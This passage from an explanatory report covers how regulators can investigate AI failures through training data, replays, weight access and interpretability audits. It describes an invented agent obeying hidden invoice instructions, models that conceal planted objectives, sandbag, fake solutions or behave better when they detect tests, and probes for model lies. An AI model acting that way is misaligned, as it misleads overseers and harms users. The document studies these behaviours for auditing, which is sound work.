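L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. The gradient ∇L measures how much a small change in each weight would alter that loss. If the training example and the output have similar gradients, training on the example would have made the output more likely, and the score is high. The Hessian, H, corrects for how the weights interact. It has a row and a column for every weight, so for K2-Horizon's flagship it would have more than 10²³ entries, and every practical method has to approximate it.

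The theory also assumes that training continued until the loss reached its minimum, which rarely happens with language models. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the scores work anyway. They chose a property, such as a grammatical rule or a fact, and identified the training documents that contained it. To confirm that the property came from those documents, they trained one model on all the data and another without them. Then they checked whether three attribution methods ranked those documents highly.

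The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the property itself, and results varied with the method, property and model size. The models were small, of the GPT-2 type, and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents that supported a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

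*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes conflicting results, in which a standard keyword search formula beats gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. Keyword search takes little compute, so it makes sense to try it first. But it only finds documents that resemble the model's output, and emergent misalignment and subliminal learning involve training data that doesn't.

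A high score also doesn't guarantee that removing an example will change the model. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the actual effects of altering the data. Matlin and colleagues describe an attempt to make a small model less toxic. Dropping the 10% of documents with the highest scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Dropping half of all documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model markedly worse at predicting ordinary text. The scores had not distinguished toxic passages from common words and stray tokens in harmless documents. When the researchers instead targeted small clusters of suspicious tokens, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its previous level.

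Tracing a behaviour to its source is harder still when it comes from reinforcement learning. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) gave a small model extra reward for answering one nonsense word with another, then tried to identify the rollouts responsible. Ranking the training steps by gradient size, without any reference to the behaviour, matched or beat the best attribution method in two of three runs. Results for individual rollouts changed from one run to the next. If a developer gives a regulator an attribution result from a single run, that result is weak evidence of where the behaviour came from.

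Nautiyal did establish the cause in a similar earlier experiment, by retraining the model without the specially rewarded rollouts. The retrained model gave the planted answer less often, by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts made no difference. A regulator can ask a developer for this kind of test. The control matters because removing any large amount of data can change a model.

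### When only the training data will do

The pretraining corpus is a poor place to start for most failures, but some allegations are about the data itself, such as that a developer collected illegal images. In those cases the model's behaviour matters little. Investigators can hash the files and compare the results with a list of hashes of known illegal images, so nobody has to look at the images. Exact hashes miss resized or cropped copies, so investigators also need hashes designed to match similar images.

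Personal data raises a similar problem. Ezell and colleagues list identifying information among the training data that can lead to incidents, since models can repeat what they have memorised. But a model may refuse to give someone's address even though it trained on it, or give the right address because it found it through a web search. Searching the corpus shows whether the address was there, but not whether the model learned it from that copy.

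In a copyright case, a model that reproduces an article almost word for word very probably trained on it, but it may also have trained on articles it doesn't reproduce. Only the training data, or good records of what went into it, can show how many works a developer copied and where it got them. OpenAI therefore had to let the plaintiffs in the New York Times' lawsuit search its training data.

Investigators also need the training data when the problem is something missing from it. Imagine a clinic whose symptom checker gives poor advice to patients over 80. The developer trained it on 200,000 patient records, of which only 1,400, or 0.7%, came from people of that age, although they make up 9% of the clinic's patients. No single record is at fault, and attribution methods can't identify missing records. An investigator has to compare the ages in the whole dataset with those of the clinic's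 patients. The gap is only a possible cause until the developer adds more records for older patients, retrains the model and finds that the advice improves.

### How training records mislead

A large training corpus contains some support for almost any explanation of a model's behaviour. An investigator who suspects that a chatbot learned a conspiracy theory from its training data will find documents that promote it, and probably others that debunk it. Finding them shows only that the explanation is possible. This is less of a problem with fine-tuning data because there is less of it, but an investigator can still focus on one shocking example and overlook a group of 250 unremarkable ones that caused the behaviour.

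The behaviour may also not come from any particular examples. Nautiyal cites research which found sycophancy spread so widely through a set of human preferences that filtering it out would have meant discarding much of the data. If the same was true of the feedback OpenAI used in April 2025, every thumbs-up could have been sincere and reasonable, and a reviewer reading them one by one would have found nothing wrong.

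Fine-tuning records may be less complete than they look. In Nautiyal's experiment, the training logs stored hashes of the rollouts instead of their text. A hash can't be turned back into text, so he had to generate new rollouts to study. Before relying on a developer's logs, an investigator should open a few entries and check that they contain the text.

A developer that fixes its data may no longer have the version that caused the problem. OpenAI filtered creature words out of its training data after it found the source of the goblins. Anyone who then asked for the current dataset would have received one with few mentions of goblins, and could have concluded that the data had never been the problem.

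## Weights: reproducing the failure on the exact model

Logs, prompts, code and training records can suggest why a model failed. To test an explanation, an investigator has to run the model, reproduce the failure, change one condition at a time and check that the fix works. This requires the weights, but the investigator rarely needs a copy of them. For most of the work, the investigator only needs access to the version that failed, running on someone else's servers with the same instructions, tools and settings as when it failed.

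### A replay step by step

In the invented housing association case, suppose the investigator has identified two possible causes of the £8,400 payment. The invoice contained hidden instructions, and the system prompt included a recent instruction to pay overdue invoices without delay.

Investigators first need to identify the model version. Its name should be in the log, and the developer's deployment records should show which weights that name referred to on the day of the failure. Ezell and colleagues want every incident report to state the exact version and runtime details such as the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) and the random seed (the number that starts the software's sequence of random choices).

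The investigator then restores everything around the model. The system prompt, invoice text and database results come from the log. A dummy payment system gives the same responses as the real one, so that no more money leaves the account. Ezell and colleagues say the runtime environment should match too, with the same serving software and, ideally, the same kind of chips.

Next, the investigator runs the recorded input many times without changing anything. If the agent never pays the wrong account, the failure may be rare, or some condition may still be missing. If it does, the investigator can start to vary one factor at a time, and then try the previous and patched versions of the model. With 1,000 runs per row, the invented results might look like this:

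| Model version | Invoice | Prompt line | Wrong payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that failed | As recorded | Present | 212 |
| The one that failed | Hidden instructions removed | Present | 4 |
| The one that failed | As recorded | Removed | 205 |
| Previous | As recorded | Present | 31 |
| Patched | As recorded | Present | 0 |
| Patched | Hidden instructions reworded | Present | 118 |

The hidden instructions account for nearly all the wrong payments, and the prompt line makes no difference beyond chance. The previous version had the same weakness to a much smaller degree, so the investigator would want to know what changed in training between versions. The patch stops little besides the original wording, but a developer that reported only the fifth row could truthfully say that the patched model had passed all 1,000 runs.

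An agent may take hundreds of steps before it fails, for example by making a wrong payment, and repeating all of them is slow. The investigator can instead restore the transcript up to the moment before the payment and let the model continue from there. This is much faster, but it only tests causes that act after that point. If the agent went wrong when it first read the invoice, every shortened run will start with that mistake already in the transcript.

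### Why identical inputs give different outputs

The same input often produces different outputs even at temperature zero, where the serving software always picks the most likely token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

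This happens because computers round these numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding when it is added to such a large number. But 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab found that a model can answer the same prompt differently, even with random sampling turned off, mainly because the number of requests a server processes together varies with how busy it is. Engineers had often blamed the chips' parallel calculations, which could finish in an unpredictable order. The software adds numbers in a different order depending on the size of the batch, so other people's traffic can slightly change the probabilities behind an answer. If two tokens are almost tied, that is enough to swap them, and the rest of the answer then builds on the new token.

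Reproducing a failure also depends on the hardware and number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared two common 16-bit formats and found that the probability of the top token varied several times more in BF16, which keeps fewer digits, than in FP16. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that these variations are negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding is therefore unlikely to explain an output that the model otherwise had almost no chance of producing, although small differences can build up over a long run.

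Thinking Machines Lab also wrote software that adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With it, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the time to process 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that widely used serving software has begun to adopt the method. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the method deals only with rounding, so at temperatures above zero an investigator also has to fix the random seed.

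A regulator could ask a developer to run a replay on such a server, where the effect of a single change is easier to see. But a repeatable answer is only one of the answers that users could have received. Using a server with a fixed order of calculation, or one with no other traffic, could also prevent a fault that depends on load from appearing, like the compiler bug that affected Claude in August 2025.

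The regulator should therefore ask for a failure rate rather than a single output, measured at the temperature and other settings that users had. The rate also gives a rough idea of the harm. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the rate by the number of uses, so a failure in 1 of 10,000 conversations would occur about 100 times a day in a service with a million daily conversations. This estimate assumes that failures are independent and conditions stay fixed, but one corrupted document in a shared database could cause hundreds of failures in an afternoon.

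### How many runs a rare failure needs

If a failure has probability *p* in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a failure that occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a 95% chance requires:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

The number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once is approximately 3 divided by the failure rate. That is 30,000 runs for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 runs, and 300 for one that occurs once in 100. If 30,000 runs produce no failure, an investigator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 10,000.

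If a failure occurs at a rate of 1 in 10,000 runs, 30,000 runs are enough to see it once, but not to measure the rate well. To estimate the rate to within about 20%, an investigator needs around 100 failures, or a million runs. If a patch halves the rate to 1 in 20,000, the investigator would have to run each version about 470,000 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level.

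Whether this is practical depends on the length of each run and the rate limit, the maximum amount of text that the developer lets a customer process per minute. The table shows how long 30,000 runs would take, assuming the servers can keep up:

| Rate limit | Chats of 10,000 tokens | Agent runs of 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens a minute | 5 hours | 21 days |
| 40 million tokens a minute | 7.5 minutes | 12.5 hours |
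| 400 million tokens a minute | 45 seconds | 75 minutes |

At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the chats would cost $900 and the agent runs $90,000 for each condition in the replay. The two higher limits come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which reports that OpenAI gave its outside investigators 40 million tokens a minute at first and later 400 million. The investigators used about $400,000 in free credits over six days, mostly on a different model, because they had no access to the main one involved.

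A regulator that gets "access to the model" with an ordinary customer's usage limit may be unable to reproduce the failure. For the EU's own evaluations of general-purpose models, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows a decision requesting access to set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how quickly the system responds) and throughput (how much it can process).

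After an incident, an investigator often needs far fewer runs than these figures suggest, because the log contains an input that led to the failure. A rate of 1 in 10,000 across all conversations could mean that every conversation has a tiny chance of failing, or that one unusual kind of request fails half the time. In the second case, ten runs of the recorded input would almost certainly reproduce the failure. The investigator also learns which case applies by running that input first.

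If the failure rate is still tiny on the recorded input, some methods need fewer runs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many answers at once and repeatedly shift computation to the partial answers that seem closest to the failure. They judge closeness from the model's internal activity, so an investigator with only text outputs couldn't use their version. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) instead predicts how risks grow between a small test and full deployment, using far fewer queries than the deployment. Such a forecast could help a regulator judge how many people a failure may have reached, but it can't show what caused a particular person's case.

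### What white-box access adds

All the methods described so far, except that of Liu and colleagues, work through a hosted model that accepts and returns text. White-box access also lets a regulator train the model further, examine its internal activity, and directly check which model is running.

Further training can bring out behaviour that a repair has suppressed. Suppose a developer has trained a health chatbot to stop telling people to give up prescribed medicine. The investigator could briefly train the repaired model on a few examples of the old advice and measure how quickly it starts giving similar advice about other drugs. A quick return would suggest that the repair had mostly hidden the behaviour. Training on bad advice can also create bad behaviour that wasn't there before, so the investigator would need to give the same training to a similar model that never had the problem.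 Without that comparison, the developer could fairly object that the investigator had caused the failure.

A model's internal activity can give clues about what drove an output when the text alone leaves several explanations open. For example, an agent that obeyed hidden instructions may or may not have represented them internally as coming from a stranger. Investigators need interpretability tools to read this activity reliably, and those tools have weaknesses.

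The identity check is the simplest of the three. An investigator who can reach the server can hash the weights file and compare the result with a hash recorded at the time of the failure. An investigator without that access has to check indirectly, through the model's outputs. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be very unusual for the claimed model. It has to allow for honest hosts that change the temperature or add a default system prompt, so a mismatch in outputs doesn't by itself prove that a company swapped the model.

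If the log includes the random seed, it may help an investigator check whether the model provided is the one that produced the recorded answer. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes thousands of requests to OpenAI's models with fixed seeds, in which repeated outputs differed at only a few token positions. An investigator could therefore check, for each token in the recorded answer, whether the model provided would have picked the same one. Frequent disagreement would suggest a different model or different settings.

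### A hosted model or a copy of the weights

A developer can offer all the white-box functions on its own servers. Ezell and colleagues suggest on-site access or a special interface to the model's internals, with technical support. The Commission's regulation lists access to the weights and hosting infrastructure and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" during an interaction. Some of this access is already routine. Researchers made GPT-4o malicious by training it on insecure code through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, without receiving its weights.

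| Task | Hosted, text only | Hosted, with white-box functions | Copy of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay recorded inputs | Yes | Yes | Only after rebuilding the surrounding system |
| Train the model further | If the developer offers a service for it | Yes | Yes |
| Read internal activity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Confirm the version | Indirectly | Yes, with a hash from the time of the failure | Yes, with a hash from the time of the failure |
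| Keep tests hidden from the developer | No | Only with safeguards | Yes |
| Continue if the developer closes or refuses to cooperate | No | No | Yes |

For replay, a copy of the weights is usually worse than the original deployment. It comes without the scaffolding, filters and serving software, any of which may have caused the failure. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that identical open models have performed differently at different hosts, probably because of differences in input templates, number formats and serving software. A regulator running its own copy would introduce differences too. It would also need a lot of hardware. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone would fill the memory of 70 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

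The main argument for a copy is independence from the developer. A developer that hosts the investigation can watch the tests, work out what the regulator suspects and prepare its defence. A dishonest one could substitute a safer model. The Commission can address the first problem by requiring the developer to disable logging of the Commission's access where necessary to protect the evaluation. A hash computed under the investigator's control addresses much of the second problem.

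A regulator's own copy of the weights could be worth having if the developer is collapsing, refuses to cooperate or is suspected of tampering, but it would also give thieves another place to steal them from. For most failures, a hosted model with the right functions gives an investigator better evidence than a copy, because the system around it is closer to the one that failed.

### Keeping the old version

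No kind of access helps if the version that failed no longer exists. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model and every model it deploys for significant internal use for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, objected to that last condition and suggested arranging for someone else to take over the weights if the company closes.

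OpenAI's best-known statement on preserving weights is much less formal. In a May 2025 post quoted in TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would keep GPT-4's weights on "a special hard drive" for future historians. That covers only one model, and a social media post is weak assurance for a regulator.

Keeping a model running costs much more than storing its weights. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with the number of models served. The company retired Opus 3 in January 2026 but still offers it to paying users, and it has not committed to doing the same for every later model. A model may also be retired from one product but remain available in another. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February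 13, 2026, with no change to the API at that time. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* gave users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice for o3, again for removal from ChatGPT only. A regulator who hears of a failure after the notice period may still be able to run the same model through the API, though without ChatGPT's prompt and tools.

Promises about released models may also not cover the version a regulator needs. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 was live for only a few days under the same name as the versions before and after it, so a company could keep one set of weights called GPT-4o and lose that one. The model that mainly drove the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was never meant for release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI told METR that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model after the incident, and that its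 own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a reasonable response to an attack, but it prevented outside investigators, who could read what the model had done, from testing why it had done it.

A preservation order should therefore name the exact version and cover the serving software, compiler versions, settings, prompts and scaffolding needed to restart it. Anthropic's commitment mentions only the weights. Someone who ran the weights on different serving software would have a working model but might not be able to reproduce the failure.

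### How replays mislead

A hosted model may have changed without notice. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. They sent each one the letter "x", asked for a single token in reply, and recorded the probabilities of the most likely tokens. They took an abrupt shift in these probabilities as a sign of a possible change, and counted 37 such shifts at 7 of 10 hosting companies. One was in xAI's Grok 4, and none were in 19 OpenAI models. When they asked four of the companies about earlier shifts, two didn't answer and two declined to give details.

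The shifts are suspected changes, since only the hosts know what they did, and the test can't distinguish new weights from new hardware. But the test detected a single step of fine-tuning in laboratory trials, and it costs about 14 cents a year per model. Only 23% of the reachable models on one large marketplace returned the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only text. It finds inputs for which tiny changes to a model visibly alter the output, then sends them repeatedly.

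Both methods compare a model's current behavior with its earlier behavior, so someone must have started monitoring before the failure. A regulator could run such checks continuously on widely used models at little cost. A regulator that starts only after an incident can detect later changes but can't show that the model it is testing is the one that failed.

A replay can also miss a failure because models sometimes behave better when they detect signs of a test. A dummy payment system with an account called "test_user" is an obvious sign. If the housing association's agent pays the right account in every replay, the investigator should look for such clues before concluding that the agent is safe. The investigator can also replay ordinary payments from the log. If the agent now asks for confirmation on invoices that it paid without question in real use, the replay has changed its behaviour,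 and the absence of the failure is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

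## Interpretability tools: what looking inside the model adds

A replay can show that an agent stops sending money to the wrong account when investigators remove the hidden instructions from the invoice, but it can't show how the model represented those instructions internally. Researchers have built interpretability tools to help answer such questions.

A model's weights stay the same from one request to the next, but its internal activity changes with every token. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes this activity as long lists of numbers, called activations, that the model computes between reading words and producing new ones. Each layer, or stage of the calculation, produces one list per token. A single number rarely means anything by itself, so an investigator needs a tool to interpret the whole list.

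### The main tools

A probe is a small classifier that investigators train on activations. To build a lie detector, they collect honest and dishonest replies, record the activations behind each one, and have software find the combination of numbers that best separates the two groups. The simplest probe calculates

score = *w* · *h* + *b*

where *h* is the list of activations, *w* sets how much each number counts, and *b* shifts the cut-off. A high score means that the activity resembles the activity behind the labelled lies.

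A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a few "features" from a very long list. It learns the list without labels, by trying to rebuild each activation from as few features as possible. A person or another model then looks at the texts in which a feature is strongest and names it, for example, "AI regulation". Some newer tools produce sentences instead. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Better reconstructions earn a higher reward. A related tool, the activation oracle, is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

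Steering changes the activations while the model runs. Investigators might average the activations for honest replies and for dishonest ones, and add a multiple (α) of the difference:

*h*′ = *h* + α(*h*̄ honest − *h*̄ dishonest)

If the output changes as predicted, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, the investigators have evidence that this direction influences the behaviour.

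Finally, investigators can run the model from before and after fine-tuning on the same ordinary text, subtract one set of activations from the other, and decode the difference into words. The words may reveal what the fine-tuning was about, even if the investigators haven't seen the fine-tuning data.

| Tool | What the developer has to provide | What a good result can support |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations from the failed run and from labelled examples | The activity in this run resembles the activity in known cases of lying |
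| Sparse or natural language autoencoder | Activations, and either the finished tool or the means to train one | The model represented a certain concept at this point in the text |
| Steering | The ability to change activations during a run | Changing this representation changes the behaviour |
| Comparison before and after fine-tuning | Activations from both checkpoints | This round of fine-tuning changed how the model represents a certain subject |

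All four tools work on a hosted model with white-box functions. But natural language autoencoders are built from copies of the model, so the developer would usually have to supply the autoencoders.

### A hidden objective and four teams

The best-known test of these tools is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic ran in 2025. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* describes how they trained a version of Claude to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers in training, even when this conflicted with what people want. The model learned of about 52 invented biases in these programs, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, whether or not it belonged there. The researchers then trained the model to conceal its objective.

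Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective. The three that had its weights and samples of its training data found the objective, and the fourth, which had only API access, did not. Marks described teams spending "a few days" on such audits.

Every successful team had training data as well as the weights. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success "relied heavily on access to samples of the training data". No team had the weights without the data, so the results don't show how much each contributed. One of the internal tools also drew on the data, because Anthropic had trained its sparse autoencoder on the documents that planted the objective.

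In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and used an autoencoder that had not been trained on those documents. They found a feature that was active where the model exploited the biases, for example where it added pointless decimal places or recommended films. In the original Llama, the same feature responded mostly to chemistry and other technical text, so its usual meaning would not have revealed the objective. The researchers knew what they were looking for, and they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

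Better evidence that internal tools can make up for missing data comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who had an AI investigator use their natural language autoencoder on the model from Anthropic's game. The investigator found the root cause more often than investigators with other tools, and could do so without the training data. However, the test covered only one planted objective, in a model that the same company had built.

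In another game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that deliberately underperformed on tests, and a team of investigators had to tell them apart from normal ones. According to a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, the investigators classified one of five models correctly using probes and black-box methods, and two of five once they could also fine-tune the models. Tossing a coin for each model would have averaged 2.5 correct. Sparse autoencoders showed promise, but the researchers tried them only after the game, when they knew the answers. The result is a reason for caution about these methods, but one team of investigators and five models are too few to estimate how often the methods fail.

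### Prompts against internal tools

Games between people are slow, and players can't repeat one once they know the answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, and 56 target models made from Llama 3.3 70B. Each target had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The investigator questioned a target, used whatever extra tool it had, and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each combination of target and tool.

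Three of the tools change how the investigator prompts the target. Prefilling forces the target to begin its answer with chosen words. User sampling makes it write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion gives it raw text to continue, outside any conversation. In the "scaffolded" versions, a helper model writes varied prompts, runs them all and gives the investigator the results.

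| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, unscaffolded | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The scaffolded tools did best largely because the investigator used the others poorly. It never tried unscaffolded text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it had prefilling, it often chose opening words that the target would probably have produced anyway. With scaffolding, the investigator did not have to make these decisions.

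The investigator also struggled to use what the internal tools found. In the model that faked programming solutions, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffold to matter less as investigators become more capable. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, so a stronger model or a human expert might get more from the same features.

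In some cases an internal tool made a large difference. One set of models argued against regulating AI whenever somebody raised specific legislation. On one of these models, the investigator identified this behavior in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle. But scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, which don't use the model's internals, each succeeded in 15.

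The results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the targets. Some targets learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it, and others from 3,000 conversations demonstrating it. The researchers then trained all of them to conceal the behaviour. The milder version of this training used only examples of good concealment, while the stronger one also penalised the model for revealing the behaviour. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with mild concealment training, but 22.2% of the time on models trained on conversations with strong concealment training.

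On the easier group, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. Wherever the concealment training was strong, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points. On the hardest group, no tool of any kind beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. A regulator usually can't tell which of these groups a commercial model most resembles, so it can't assume that the favourable results apply.

Honesty steering did harm because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator then pursued false leads. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found a smaller effect of this kind in medical models. They trained 163 versions of a small Llama model to favour a particular answer because of the patient's sex, age or race; some, for example, chose lower doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor tried to describe the bias, and another model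 scored the description from 1 to 5. All three internal tools in the study helped with the race bias, but honesty steering lowered the average score on the age bias by 0.21.

Each use of a tool used up two of the auditor's 15 turns, so an unhelpful tool also left fewer turns for questions. Ordinary questioning worked best on models that mentioned the bias in their chain of thought (a correlation of 0.79), so a regulator has reason to read the chain of thought closely before asking for anything from inside the model.

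### Access compared with queries and computing power

The value of internal access also depends on what the investigator wants to find out. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied three audit tasks. In each, they varied how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how large a probe the auditor could train.

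One task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups of people, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers and gave the auditor between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifier's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

This makes sense, because a gap between two groups is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. Suppose a lender's model approves 30% of applicants from one group and 20% from another, and a regulator tests 50 invented applicants from each. The standard error of the estimated gap is:

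√(0.30 × 0.70 / 50 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 50) ≈ 0.086, or 8.6 percentage points

That is almost as large as the gap. With 5,000 applicants from each group, the standard error falls to 0.86 points, and the regulator has a clear answer without looking inside the model.

In another task, a dishonest developer returned the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Goyal and colleagues measured detection by the chance that a manipulated response would get a higher score than an honest one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.5 no matter how many queries it made. Seeing the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, the last internal layer another 0.06, and the layer closest to the input 0.05. The developer had chosen plausible substitute answers, but the model's internal activity still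 carried traces of the wrong input.

These two tasks used classifiers with only five inputs, and the effects could be much larger or smaller in a language model. If a regulator suspects substitution, a hash of the weights is more direct evidence than a probe, although it doesn't prove that those weights produced a particular answer.

The remaining task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Without internal access, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts scored 0.90 on the same measure. With access to one internal layer, it scored 0.92 using 100 transcripts and 0.98 using all 3,000. Each layer further from the output added 0.01 or less.

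These figures apply to the kind of lie the probe was trained on, which the models told because they were instructed to deceive. On other kinds of lie, even probes with full access and the most data averaged 0.67, compared with 0.99 on the familiar kind. For two models, the probes did no better than chance on lies in which the model chose a different answer because the user had expressed a harmful intention. A developer that offers a regulator a lie detector should therefore say which kinds of lie it has tested the detector on. A very high score on instructed lies is weak evidence that the detector would catch a chatbot that misled a customer without being told to.

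Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company that refuses to let regulators inspect the inside of its model could agree to let them run many more queries instead. This would work well for investigating a discrimination complaint but poorly for investigating suspected tampering.

### Planted behaviours and natural failures

Most of this evidence comes from behaviours that researchers planted, and the investigators knew there was something to find. Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, and wrong guesses were not penalised. The benchmark therefore can't show how often an investigator would wrongly report a hidden objective in a model without one. This matters to a regulator because such an error could lead to a false accusation. The sandbagging game included normal models, and its investigators did very poorly.

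Planted behaviours can also be easier to see. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research by Julian Minder and others in which an AI agent compared a model's activations from before and after narrow fine-tuning. It inferred the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that only used prompts. A behaviour that emerges gradually from a mixture of training data may leave no such concentrated trace. Training can also damage a model in ways that distort the results. Wang, Bau and Wallace re-examined two collections of test models and found that some had lost much of their ability to hold an ordinary conversation. In one collection, a simple method of decoding activations into words worked better on the less damaged models. Some published results may therefore understate what that method could find in an undamaged commercial model.

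In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected odd responses by several models, mostly to real users' prompts, and had an AI agent look for the cause by editing the prompt. For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a small function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30. The original names had suggested a range that the arithmetic did not produce.

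The researchers then asked another model to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. It always saw the transcript, and sometimes it could also use an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. Across 1,294 predictions about Gemma, none of the tools detectably improved its accuracy. Other predictor models did no better with the tools, and an overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better ways of using them didn't help either.

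Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference from the auditing games to the kind of clue available. In a model with a planted secret, the tool often reveals a concept that is absent from the conversation, and that concept is the secret. In a natural failure, the cause is usually something in the prompt. The tool shows that the model represented the input names and the range, which anyone could guess from the transcript, but not that one caused the other. A judge found an explicit statement of cause in the natural language autoencoder's output for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

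The test favours prompt experiments, because the researchers kept only behaviours that an edit to the prompt could explain. Internal tools might still help where no edit can settle the question, but many of the failures a regulator investigates will be of the kind the researchers tested. Each investigation cost $1 to $2 in fees for the AI agent and produced a measured change in behaviour.

### What developers have found with their own tools

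The strongest argument for internal tools is that developers use them on real models and sometimes find faults. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several cases from Anthropic's pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6. In one, early versions sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts entirely in English. In five such transcripts, the natural language autoencoder's descriptions mentioned the foreign language long before the model wrote any of it, as though the user's "real" language were in question. The prompt in the Russian case mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne".

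The team suspected that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the data and found such examples. Retraining without them would have tested the explanation directly, but the case still shows how investigators can use an internal tool to work out which data to look for.

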